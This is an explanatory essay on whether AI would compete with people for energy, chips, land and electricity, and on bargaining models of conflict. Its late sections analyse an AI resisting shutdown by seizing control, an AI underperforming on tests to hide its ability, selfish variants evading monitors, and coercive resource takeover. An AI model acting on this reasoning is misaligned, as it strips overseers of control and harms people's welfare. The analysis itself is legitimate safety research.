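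Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. A chip that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second on 1,000 watts uses 10⁻¹² joules per calculation, enough to erase about 350 million bits at the limit. If each calculation has to erase about 350 bits, the chip uses about a million times the minimum energy.

Davidson and colleagues also estimate that chips could become about a million times better as they approach the limit, but only about 100 times better with the current kind of technology. At 40% a year, a hundredfold improvement takes about 14 years and a millionfold improvement about 41. The IEA reports that the gains are gradually slowing, so both could take longer.

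Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could become about a trillion times more efficient. They assume that training the first AI as capable as top human experts will take 10²⁹ calculations. A person learns with the equivalent of about 10²⁴, so matching human learning would be a 100,000-fold improvement. They guess that software could then become ten million times more efficient than the brain, but stress that this figure is very uncertain.

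If these estimates are roughly right, an AI with a satiable goal might need very little energy. Chips a million times more efficient could do all the work of today's data centres on about 55 kilowatts, as much as two or three dozen electric kettles use. If an AI with an unlimited goal kept increasing its compute 2.5-fold a year, the same efficiency gain could hold its energy use constant for only about 15 years.

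Reversible computing might get around Landauer's limit. It keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it doesn't have to erase anything. An ordinary adder turns 3 and 5 into 8 and discards the inputs, while a reversible one could keep the 3 alongside the 8, so that the 5 can be recovered. In principle, such a step requires no minimum amount of energy.

In practice, a reversible computer needs extra memory, still has to erase errors, and saves energy mainly by running slowly. In many designs, halving the speed roughly halves the energy used per step, so doing the same work in the same time takes twice as many chips. An AI that used reversible computing could use less electricity but would need more material for chips.

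Davidson and colleagues also estimate how far chip production could expand once efficiency had reached its limits. Energy captured on Earth could support about 100,000 times as much computing hardware, and capturing all of the Sun's output could support a billion times as much as that. Increasing the electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025 by a factor of 100,000 would take about 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth. These are estimates of physical limits and leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

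### The time signals take to travel

A larger computer also has to send signals further. Light travels about 15 centimetres during one cycle of a chip that runs at two billion cycles a second. A signal in optical fibre takes about five millionths of a second, or 10,000 cycles, to cross a one-kilometre site, and about a tenth of a second, or 200 million cycles, to reach the other side of the world.

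For work that divides into independent parts, such as checking which of many large numbers are prime, this delay hardly matters. It matters more for training, because the chips must combine their results regularly. Suppose two sites 2,000 kilometres apart exchange results every ten seconds. A signal takes about 0.02 seconds to go there and back, so the delay adds only 0.2% to the training time. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

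The delay would be much more serious across the solar system. A signal takes about 17 minutes to travel the distance from Earth to the Sun and back, enough time for 100 of those ten-second training steps. An AI that had to think as a single system would gain less from hardware the farther away it was. It could still use distant hardware for separate jobs or to run copies of itself, so the delay limits the size of a tightly connected mind much more than the total number of computers an AI might want.

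## Whether AI and people need the same resources

Premise 3 is about rival resources. A resource is rival if one party's use makes it unavailable to another. A kilowatt-hour that runs a chip can't also heat a house, but any number of companies can run the same algorithm at once. Nearly every physical thing that AI uses is rival, so whether its use leaves less for people depends largely on whether the supply can grow.

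If AI companies buy more chips, manufacturers can build more factories, and other buyers may eventually be no worse off. The supply of land, and of sunlight reaching Earth, is fixed. Grid connections and gas turbines fall in between, because their supply can grow but barely does in the first few years after demand rises. AI companies and other buyers can therefore compete fiercely for a resource that will be plentiful ten years later.

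### What AI uses and who else needs it

| Input | Who else needs it | How the supply can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, including memory | Buyers of phones, computers and cars | New factories, in a few years |
| Electricity | Almost everyone | New power plants and lines, often in several years |
| Copper and gallium | Makers of cables and electronics | New mines and refineries, often in many years |
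| Fresh water | Households and farms | Very little in dry regions |
| Land | Households, farms and wildlife | Fixed |
| Sunlight on Earth | Crops and other plants | Fixed |

AI's share of the world's demand for most of these resources is still small. The political scientist Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, puts data centres at about 1.5% of the world's electricity use, and at no more than 2% of its demand for copper and silicon by 2030. An exception is gallium, a metal used in electronics, where data centres could account for more than a tenth of demand. Politics also limits the supply of gallium, since China refines most of it and restricted exports in 2023.

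Data centres can take a much larger share of electricity and water locally, because both are hard to move over long distances. They use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and in 2022 the country's grid operator stopped accepting new data centres unless they could generate their own power. Data centres can also need millions of gallons of water a day for cooling, and two-thirds of the American ones built since 2022 are in regions where water is scarce. But according to Van de Graaf, the power plants that supply data centres use far more water than the data centres themselves, so AI's demand for water depends heavily on where its electricity comes from.

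Land is rarely a constraint today. A 5-gigawatt site planned in Abu Dhabi covers 10 square miles, or 26 square kilometres. At that density, all the world's data centres would fit into less than 300 square kilometres. Powering them with sunlight would take much more land. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a rough figure of ten million joules of sunlight per square metre of land per day, an average of 116 watts. If solar panels turned a fifth of that into electricity, today's data centres would need about 2,400 square kilometres of panels, slightly less than the area of Luxembourg. If they used a hundred times as much electricity, the panels would cover an area about the size of the United Kingdom. An expanding AI would therefore be more likely to compete with people for land to collect energy than for land to house its computers.

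### Memory chips and the price of phones

Memory chips are the clearest current example of AI taking something that other buyers want. *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), by the market research firm IDC, describes the situation as a "zero-sum game" because a silicon wafer used for AI memory can't also supply a phone or laptop.

IDC expected production of the two main kinds of memory to rise in 2026, DRAM by 16% and NAND by 17%. Other buyers could still get less if AI took a larger share. For example, if AI took 35 of 100 units one year and half of 116 units the next, everyone else's supply would fall from 65 units to 58.

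In December 2025, IDC's pessimistic scenario for 2026 was a 5.2% fall in phone sales and a 6–8% rise in the average price. A year later, IDC expected sales to fall by 14% and the average price to rise by 28.7% (Gangwar, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, 2026). By then, AI orders and supply agreements took up about half of the available memory capacity. Manufacturers shipped 22% fewer phones in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (IDC, *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

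The increase in the average price doesn't mean that the same phone costs 29% more. IDC (2026) reported in August that memory costs had risen by more than 300% in a year and that manufacturers were dropping their cheapest models. Dropping cheap models raises the average even if no phone's price changes. For example, if a company sells 50 phones at $100 and 50 at $500, the average is $300. If it stops making half of the cheap ones, the average rises by 22%, to $367.

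Buyers of cheap phones lose the most. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Gangwar reports that IDC expects no relief until the second half of 2028, partly because AI and other servers will probably get the new memory capacity first. The supply of memory can grow, but phone buyers will have experienced it as nearly fixed for about three years.

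### Household electricity bills

A large new customer can lower other people's electricity bills by helping to pay for existing power plants and lines, but it can also raise them if the utility has to build more.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $80 million a year, pays 4 cents for the fuel to generate each kilowatt-hour, and sells a billion kilowatt-hours a year. It has to charge 12 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover its costs. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the utility can supply them with its existing equipment, the price falls to 10.4 cents. If the utility has to spend another $20 million a year on equipment, the price stays at 12 cents, and if it has to spend more than that, everyone's price rises.

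Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found that data centres lowered American electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. On average, 10% more data centre capacity in a state reduced residential prices by about 0.4%. Companies might have chosen states where electricity was going to stay cheap, so Watten and colleagues based their estimate on the length of the highways planned for each state in 1947. Internet cables often follow these highways and attract data centres, but the 1947 plan should have little other effect on today's electricity prices once the estimate accounts for population and economic output.

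The method has weaknesses. The highway plan predicts data centre capacity only moderately well, although the statistical test allows for this. Prices in states with long highways may also have changed differently for reasons unrelated to data centres. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, a research institute funded largely by the electricity industry.

Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?*, studied individual utilities and reached the opposite result. They found that the arrival of data centres between 2010 and 2024 raised residential prices by 2.1% and average prices by 2.7%. Prices rose less where utilities made fuller use of their equipment, as the example above suggests. Rutgers Policy Lab (2026) compared household bills in ZIP codes with data centres to those in places where bills had previously been similar. It estimated an increase of about $0.90 a month,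 which was not statistically significant.

Up to 2024, the effect was probably small, and researchers disagree about its direction. Most of that period came before the largest AI sites. Watten and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to those sites, because shortages of turbines and transformers can make new capacity more expensive than old.

There is better evidence of a price increase in the region served by PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners commit to having their plants available in a future year. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for the following year, and has been at least $325 in each auction since, according to New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). New plants could not open fast enough to keep up with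 the expected demand. Utility Dive reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion, or 46% of the cost of the last four auctions, to data centres. In the December 2025 auction, almost all of the cost attributed to data centres came from ones not yet built.

From January to July 2026, these charges added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to the wholesale price of electricity, or 9% of the total, according to Utility Dive (2026). A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 more if its supplier passed on the full amount. The wholesale price had risen by about $37 in a year, so the charges account for at most 28% of the increase. Data centres may have contributed more, since the monitor's figure leaves out their effect on fuel and transmission costs. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) notes that PJM was also the exception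 in a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, which otherwise found no sign that growing demand raised prices.

In Texas, the location of new power plants could affect how much data centres raise household electricity prices. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled 371 data centre projects announced in the state, with a total demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. If companies could add gas-fired generation only at existing plants, the projects would raise household prices in the summer half of the year by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $15 a month. If they could also build gas plants next to the data centres, the increase would be 0.92 cents. About two-thirds of the higher figure comes from wholesale prices and the rest from charges for new power lines. Many announced projects never open,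 so these are estimates of what could happen rather than forecasts.

Most of these estimates cover all data centres, including those that do little AI work. They also concern disputes among people. A family that pays more for electricity or can't find a cheap phone is competing with the companies that build data centres, and indirectly with everyone who uses AI. People can settle such disputes by changing the rules. In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge meant to protect other customers from higher electricity bills. These cases show that AI uses resources people need, as premise 3 requires, but not what would happen if an AI wanted those resources for itself.

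### Korinek's model of a shared fixed resource

Korinek's work on humans and machines that absorb scarce resources includes a mathematical model of what happens when the supply of one resource can't grow. In Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, people and machines both work, and both need part of the output to maintain themselves and multiply. They share a fixed factor T, such as land or energy. In a simple version, output is

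Y = √(T × (H + aM))

where H is the number of people, M is the number of machines, and a is how productive a machine is compared with a person. As an illustration, let T be 100, and suppose that each person and each machine needs one unit of output to keep going.

Without machines, the economy can support 100 people. Adding one more person's labor would raise output by only half a unit, because all the workers share the same land. A machine that is *a* times as productive as a person therefore adds *a*/2 units and uses up one. If *a* is below 2, each machine leaves less for people. If *a* is above 2, the first machines produce more than they use, so the economy can support more people.

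| Machine productivity (a) | Largest number of people | Largest number of machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, with no machines | 100, with no people |
| 4 | 133, with 67 machines | 400, with no people |
| 10 | 278, with 222 machines | 1,000, with no people |

In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), Korinek uses the term "absorption frontier" for the full set of combinations of people and machines that the economy can sustain. If machines are unproductive, they compete with people along the whole frontier. Productive machines can help people at first and compete with them later. With a = 4, the number of people the economy can sustain rises from 100 to 133 as the first 67 machines arrive, then falls with each additional machine, reaching zero at 400 machines.

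The economy's long-run outcome depends largely on who owns the fixed factor, land. With 133 people and 67 machines, total output is 200 units. In a competitive market, the machines earn 67 units, just enough to maintain them. The people earn only 33 units from their work, a quarter of what they need, and get the other 100 as rent. If the machines owned the land, that rent would pay for more machines.

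Korinek describes two ways machines could gain control of more resources. They could do so legally, for instance by earning more or saving more patiently, or they could use force or other means outside the market, as computer viruses already do on a small scale. To protect people, Korinek suggests guaranteeing them a subsistence income, reserving some property rights for them, or influencing which technologies companies develop.

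If machines keep getting more productive, Korinek shows that the number of people falls towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

1. People keep control of the resources, so the economy stays at the point on the frontier that is best for them.
2. Machines have no use for any of the fixed resources needed to produce what people consume.
3. Machines need something that only human labour can produce.

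The second condition is the opposite of premise 3, so the model supports the view that a shared need for resources matters a great deal. But it also assumes much of premises 1 and 2, because its machines multiply whenever they get more than they need to maintain themselves. An AI with a satiable goal would not behave like this. The model also follows the economist Thomas Malthus in assuming that population grows when incomes rise, whereas people in rich countries tend to have fewer children. And it holds T constant, which would be wrong if machines could get their energy from beyond Earth.

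### Computing in orbit

Some companies want to move data centres into space. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to put its AI chips on solar-powered satellites, and said it would launch two prototypes by early 2027. Also in November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia data centre chip. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres.

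The main attraction of putting data centres in orbit is sunlight. A panel in an orbit that avoids Earth's shadow receives about 118 million joules per square metre per day, roughly 12 times Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure for land. A data centre there would need no grid connection, cooling water or farmland. But with no air or water to carry heat away, it would have to radiate all its heat into space. At 27°C, a flat radiator gives off at most about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides combined. A one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiators, along with about three square kilometres of solar panels if they were 25% efficient.

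Orbital data centres would reduce competition for some resources but not for others. Their chips and memory would come from the same factories as those on the ground, so moving data centres into orbit would not make phones cheaper. Satellites also take up room in orbits that others want to use. An AI could avoid competing for chips only by making them from materials found in space, which no one can do yet.

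### Plenty of resources elsewhere

An AI that could make its own hardware in space might have no reason to compete with people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute this view to the physicist Frank Tipler, who has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an AI could take Earth's resources as well as those elsewhere, even if computers were easier to cool in space and sunlight were easier to collect in the asteroid belt. The AI would spare Earth only if taking its resources would leave the AI worse off, which they find implausible because Earth offers so much energy. Besides the sunlight that reaches it, each square metre of land holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in plants and other living things. That is only about ten days' worth of sunlight, so an AI with a long future would gain far more energy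 by collecting sunlight on the land than by burning what grows there.

This reply works for an AI with an unlimited goal, since finding plenty of resources elsewhere may change only the order in which it takes things. An AI with a satiable goal could meet all its needs from the asteroid belt if that were easier, and would then have no use for Earth. An agent with a logarithmic utility function would fall between the two, since once it had enough from elsewhere, even a small drawback to taking Earth could stop it.

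People need the Sun, which is also the nearest abundant resource. *On eating the sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. An AI might therefore want the Sun's matter as well as its light.

Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or less than one part in two billion, according to Yudkowsky in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only this fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault wouldn't miss the money, but that isn't a reason for him to hand it over. Yudkowsky also doesn't expect people to be able to buy the sunlight. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that the usual argument for trade assumes that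 the weaker side is free to refuse.

The comparison with Arnault refutes the claim that the size of the solar system is enough to keep people safe. It doesn't show that an AI would take the half-billionth of the Sun's energy that reaches Earth, because a very weak reason to spare Earth would be enough to stop it. Arnault might well give $77 to someone he cared about even slightly. If an AI's utility from energy is the fraction of the Sun's output it collects, then by Theorem 3 of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the gain from Earth's sunlight would outweigh the AI's concern for Earth only if that concern were worth less than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

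Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that cared about people could keep them alive, but argues that the size of the solar system would then hardly matter. Eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts of food energy. Even if crops turned only 0.1% of sunlight into food, growing it would take about 0.5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely an AI is to care about people at all and whether it would care in a way that suited them, since an agent can value a region and still rearrange it, as the Bit Universe illustrates.

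An AI might also leave Earth alone for fear of resistance. If trying to take Earth's sunlight carried a one-in-a-million chance of losing a thousandth of the Sun's energy, the expected loss would be 10⁻⁹ of that energy, about twice what the AI would gain. But an AI powerful enough to surround the Sun might have little to fear from people, and might see more risk in leaving them free to build a rival AI. If there were several such AIs, Earth would keep its sunlight only if each of them left it alone or was stopped by the others.

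The fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ also applies only to an AI that already has the rest of the Sun's energy. An AI still confined to Earth would give up half of the available land if it left half to people, a share about a billion times larger. Sparing people would therefore take the largest share of an AI's potential resources early in its expansion, when people would also be best able to resist.

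## Whether competition for resources leads to conflict

Phone makers already compete with AI companies for memory chips, which has made phones more expensive but hasn't led to violence. Competition alone is therefore not enough to support premise 4. An AI that wanted the same land or electricity as people might trade with them, outbid them until they couldn't afford to live, or take what it wanted by force.

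### What people could sell to a more capable AI

The usual case for trade rests on comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo described in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, because time or equipment used for one job isn't available for another.

Suppose a server running an AI can produce 100 designs or 100 translations a day, while a person can produce one design or ten translations. The server gives up one design for every translation it makes, but the person gives up only a tenth of a design. If they trade two translations for one design, the person can make ten translations and exchange them for five designs, instead of making just one. The server gets ten translations by giving up five designs, instead of the ten it would give up to make them itself.

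A May 2026 article on the economics website Econlib applies this reasoning to radiologists. AI can read chest X-rays better than radiologists can, but it may still make sense to leave conversations with patients to people, because the computing power those conversations would use could read thousands of scans instead.

Under comparative advantage, people would have something to sell, but they might not earn enough to live on. In the example, a person's ten translations save a tenth of a server's day, so no buyer would pay more for them than a tenth of the server's daily cost. If a server costs $100 a day, the person can earn at most $10. If the cost falls to $20, they can earn at most $2, which is not enough for someone who needs $5 a day for food. Econlib cites a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages move towards the cost of the compute that could replace a person's work.

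Econlib doubts that compute will become cheap enough for this to be a disaster. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. But transistors can become only about 140 times denser before they reach the size of atoms, and data centres will always need land and electricity. Better software could still reduce costs much further, despite the limit on density. If land and electricity keep compute scarce, anyone who wants more compute has a reason to bid for the land and electricity that people need.

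The economics writer Noah Smith expects well-paid jobs to survive because the supply of AI is limited. But Mohseni (2026) notes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that Smith makes an exception for a world where more energy means more computing. In that world, it could be profitable to starve people in order to run more AI.

### The horse objection

Yudkowsky points out that horses can still be sent to the glue factory once cars arrive, despite Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Horses may still have had a comparative advantage in some jobs, but most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

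*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* replies that the theory never applied to horses, because they didn't choose to trade with their owners. Ricardo compared trade between England and Portugal with each country managing alone. If a dictator of England had conquered Portugal instead, dividing the work according to comparative advantage would still have been efficient, but the Portuguese might have received nothing for their work.

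An AI strong enough to take people's property would compare the gains from trade with the gains from taking. The world has roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land could supply about 46 kilowatts on average, enough to run nearly 40 AI chips with their cooling. A selfish AI would gain more from trade only if the person's work were worth more to it than the work of those chips, minus the resources needed for the chips, the panels and the seizure. Today's AI systems would need enormous resources to seize farmland, but a far more capable AI might not.

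### Wages below the cost of living

People could also lose access to resources without anyone breaking the law. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an Epoch AI article, Barnett (2025) guesses that there is a one-in-three chance that within 20 years human wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two-in-three chance that they will within 100. The argument concerns AI that can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work.

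Barnett uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents sum to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. AI workers count as labour, so adding them lowers the wage unless A, K or W grows enough to compensate.

For example, suppose the exponents are 0.5 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.2 for land, and AI increases the supply of labour a hundredfold.

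| What grows | Total output | Wage per worker | Income from land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour 100× | 10× | 0.1× | 10× |
| Labour and capital 100× | 40× | 0.4× | 40× |
| Labour and capital 100×, technology 3× | 119× | 1.2× | 119× |

Barnett thinks better technology could keep wages up for many years, since AI would also speed up research. But productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Technology must stop improving at some point, and because the supply of land is fixed, adding more workers would then push wages down.

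In an economy without AI, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and the survivors become scarce enough to earn more. If AI workers needed less energy than a person to do the same work, wages could stay below what a person needs to survive.

The formula gives much stronger support for the direction of the change than for the dates. Barnett also lists things that could keep wages high, such as laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer to deal with people, and a reluctance to let AI manage companies.

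Low wages don't have to make people poor. In the second row of the table, workers lose 60% of their wages while landowners become 40 times richer. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people could live on investments, government support or charity. The economist Robin Hanson also expects that people could live on retirement income from what they own, as long as people and AI accept the same laws. But people who own nothing would depend on taxes or gifts from those who own something. As in Korinek's model, the outcome depends heavily on who owns the fixed resource.

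Governments could also limit the number of AIs. In the example, if labour and capital grew only tenfold, wages would fall by 37% instead of 60%. Property rights would also impose some limit, since scarce land and electricity become expensive and a new AI has to earn enough to pay for them. But the number of AIs could keep rising until each only just covered its costs, which might be far below the cost of keeping a person alive. Each company would also have a reason to exceed a legal limit, because it would keep the profits from an extra AI while workers everywhere shared the loss in wages.

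These replies all assume that people can keep what they own. Barnett warns that they could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and might then be unable to earn a living. Before AI, people who lost their property could usually still sell their labour.

### Why fighting is usually a bad deal

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a theory political scientists developed to explain wars between countries. Fighting destroys some of what the two sides want, so both could usually do better by agreeing on a division beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions.

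Suppose people and an AI want the same resources, worth 1 in total. Each side has a 50% chance of winning them all in a war that would destroy 20% of them. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both would prefer an even split, which gives each side 0.5.

The settlement can be unfair. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 0.72 from a war, while people could expect only 0.08, so people would do better to accept a tenth of the resources than to fight. The theory predicts peace in this case, but people would have given up most of the resources under threat.

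War can still break out if the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 70% and people put theirs at 80%, the AI will want at least 0.56 and people at least 0.64, which together exceed the total available. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI. Test scores can't be converted into a chance of victory, there are no earlier wars between people and AI to learn from, and people who regard AI as a mere tool may be overconfident. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff.

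Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) notes that disagreement about relative strength explains how wars start better than it explains why some last for years, since each side learns how strong the other is by fighting. Some wars happen because one side can't trust the other to keep an agreement. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war in this way even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is and will be.

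### War caused by growing power

Suppose the resources that people and an AI both want are worth 1 now and 10 later. As the AI gains computing power, its chance of winning a war rises from 0.6 to 0.9. A war costs each side 1, and whoever wins a war now keeps the resources in both periods. If people fight now, they can expect

0.4 × (1 + 10) − 1 = 3.4

If they wait, the AI will be able to expect 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 from a later war, so it will not settle for less than 8 of the 10. Even if it lets people have everything now, peace gives them at most

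1 + (10 − 8) = 3

War now gives the AI an expected 0.6 × 11 − 1 = 5.6. Both sides would do better if people got everything now and 3 later, which would give people 4 and the AI 7. But once the AI was stronger, it could get 8 by fighting. People know this, so they can't rely on its promise to accept 7, and they have a reason to strike first.

In this example, growth in the AI's power is enough to create the problem, even if its goal is limited. People may have bought the extra computing power themselves, to cure diseases or write software. People's demand for AI could therefore lead to conflict even if the AI itself sought only modest resources.

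The AI's goals still matter. Suppose people think it might later want only 2 of the 10, in which case they could get 9 by staying at peace. They would then have a reason to strike only if they were more than 93% sure that the AI would use its full strength to bargain. A growing AI with modest goals is much less likely to cause a war if people have good evidence that its goals are modest.

The AI in the example would rather wait, since it can expect at least 8 from peace and only 5.6 from war now. Monteiro and Debs (2018) observe in *An Economic Theory of War* that standard models also predict that rising countries will wait, yet Germany and Japan were rising powers when they went to war in the Second World War. Goldstein adds that a rising AI might strike first if it expected people to attack.

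Compute is especially hard to bargain over because it is a source of power as well as a resource. If people settle a dispute by giving an AI a second data centre, the AI will be stronger in the next dispute. Goldstein compares such bargains to the 1967 dispute over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would have had a decisive military advantage. Self-improvement raises the same difficulty, since an AI allowed to improve itself a little would become a little more powerful.

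Goldstein also expects a war with AI to be hard to limit. Countries sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. An AI might have no cities or civilians of its own, and its data centres might be in human cities.

Countries could also go to war over a shift in power caused by AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that this is unlikely, partly because policymakers with no experience of such AI would probably dismiss it as science fiction. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States could lower the risk by credibly committing not to trample its rivals, especially if those rivals were initially unsure of its intentions. Such a war would be fought among people, so it would not support premise 4.

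### Changing the numbers

Small changes can remove the reason to strike.

| Change to the example | War now gives people | Peace gives people at most | Is war better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 3 | Yes |
| War costs each side 2 | 2.4 | 4 | No |
| The AI's later chance of winning is 0.7 | 3.4 | 5 | No |
| The AI's chance is already 0.9 now | 0.1 | 2.1 | No |
| The AI can bind itself to accept 7 later | 3.4 | 4 | No |

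With the other numbers unchanged, war is no longer better than peace for people if it costs each side at least 1.2, or if the AI's later chance of winning is no higher than 0.86. But the table is based on the best peace terms people could hope for, so they might also strike in some of the other cases if they expected worse terms.

People have little reason to start a war against an AI that is already very strong, because they would almost certainly lose. This makes war less likely but doesn't make people any safer. With a 0.9 chance of winning, the AI could expect 0.9 × 11 − 1 = 8.9 from fighting at once, so even a peaceful deal would leave people at most 2.1 of the total of 11. People are most likely to strike first when they still have a good chance of winning but expect to lose it soon.

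Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. Fearon has argued that bargaining can still prevent war when power shifts gradually, so several small increases in computing power may be less dangerous than a sudden jump of the same total size.

### What would restrain a much stronger AI

Mohseni sets a higher standard than the absence of war, asking when a deal would leave people better off than they were before AI. Let x be the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as before. An AI that doesn't care about people will accept a deal that gives them more than this only if

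x < D + H

D is the fraction of its full output that the AI would lose without people's contribution, such as labour or chips. H is the fraction that people could make it lose in a conflict.

Suppose people need 10% of the resources, which is also enough for them to keep contributing. If the AI depends on them for 5% of its output and they could destroy another 8%, a good deal is possible, because the total of 13% exceeds the 10% they need. Once the AI can do all their work itself, only the 8% remains, which isn't enough. If the AI then becomes ten times as productive while people can do only the same amount of damage, the share they could destroy falls to 0.8%. Mohseni assumes that people's leverage will shrink in this way as AI becomes more capable, but doesn't prove it.

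Competition between AIs for human partners could raise people's share, but only up to D, which reaches zero when the AIs no longer need people. Competition among people would lower their share. If an AI can buy what it needs from several identical groups, each group gets only what it could have had without a deal. A group that controlled all the advanced chip factories might therefore keep its leverage long after everyone else had lost theirs.

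An AI that cared about people could leave them enough without needing them or fearing them. Let w be the weight it gives to people's welfare, with the rest going to its own goal. Once it no longer depends on people, Mohseni finds that w must be at least

kx / (kx + b)

where k is how much the AI can achieve with all the resources, and b is the value people put on their standard of living before AI, about 0.63 in the model. If people need a tenth of the resources, w must be at least 14% when k is 1, 94% when k is 100, and 99.4% when k is 1,000. The exact percentages depend on how one measures the two kinds of value. The trend depends on an insatiable goal, for which the AI's gain from extra resources keeps growing compared with people's. With a satiable goal, or if technology reduced what people need as fast as it made the AI more productive, the necessary weight could stay well below 100%.

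Mohseni accepts that an AI could leave people alone if it could get what it wants without using their resources. The relationship would no longer benefit both sides, but people would keep what they had.

### Rights, contracts and verification

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that they have more to lose from a war. Suppose an AI gains 2 units a year from trading with people, and could gain 15 by seizing their property, which would end the trade. If each year's gain is worth 10% less to it than the previous year's, continued trade is worth 20 in total, so the AI would gain more by keeping to its contracts. If it later learned to do most of people's work and trade brought in only 1 unit a year, continued trade would be worth 10, and the AI would gain more by seizing the property.

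Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AIs from their argument because such systems may need nothing from people. A law could still protect people if someone enforced it, but Mohseni points out that the enforcer would have to be another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself, so people's safety would depend on how reliable that enforcer was. Mohseni therefore recommends building ways to bind AI to future terms while people can still stop its development.

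People would also need to verify how capable the AI was, and it might hide its ability. In Mohseni's model, an AI that expects people to halt it if they discover its ability has a reason to perform badly on tests, whether or not its goals match theirs. If continuing is worth 100 to the AI and the tests catch 90% of attempts to hide, an attempt is worth 10 on average, so the AI should still hide its ability whenever the drawbacks of doing so are smaller than that. A rule that halted every highly capable AI would therefore encourage even AIs that meant no harm to hide their ability.

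An agreement with today's AIs might not survive selection among their successors. Suppose most variants leave 10% of their resources to people, while a new one keeps everything. If variants grow in proportion to what they keep, the new one spreads unless penalties take at least 10% of its resources on average. Monitors that catch a quarter of such variants and take half their resources impose an average loss of 12.5%, which is enough to stop the spread. If the monitors catch only 15%, the average loss falls to 7.5% and the selfish variant spreads, much as slight cheats do in Ely and Szentes's model.

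### Conflict over shutdown and control

An AI with all the computers it could ever use might still fight to stay switched on. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, describes an AI that earns one point for every step it runs. At each step there is a probability p that people shut it down for good. The AI can instead take control at a one-time cost C and keep running forever. Taking control is the better choice if

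C < g / (1 − g) − 1 / (1 − g(1 − p))

where g measures the AI's patience, or how much a point in the next step is worth to it compared with a point now.

With a discount factor of g = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the AI expects 99 points if it takes control and about 50 if it doesn't, so it should fight if it would lose fewer than about 49 points in the fight. With g = 0.9 and a 10% risk, the limit is only 3.7 points. An AI with g = 0.5 shouldn't fight even if the risk is 50% and it would lose no points in the fight, because it cares too little about the future to give up the point it could earn now.

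Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose the patient AI had only a 50% chance of success and people would shut it down if it failed. It could then expect 49.5 points from trying, slightly less than from cooperating, so it shouldn't try even if trying had no other drawback. More computing power could make trying worthwhile by improving its chances, even if it had no other use for the computers.

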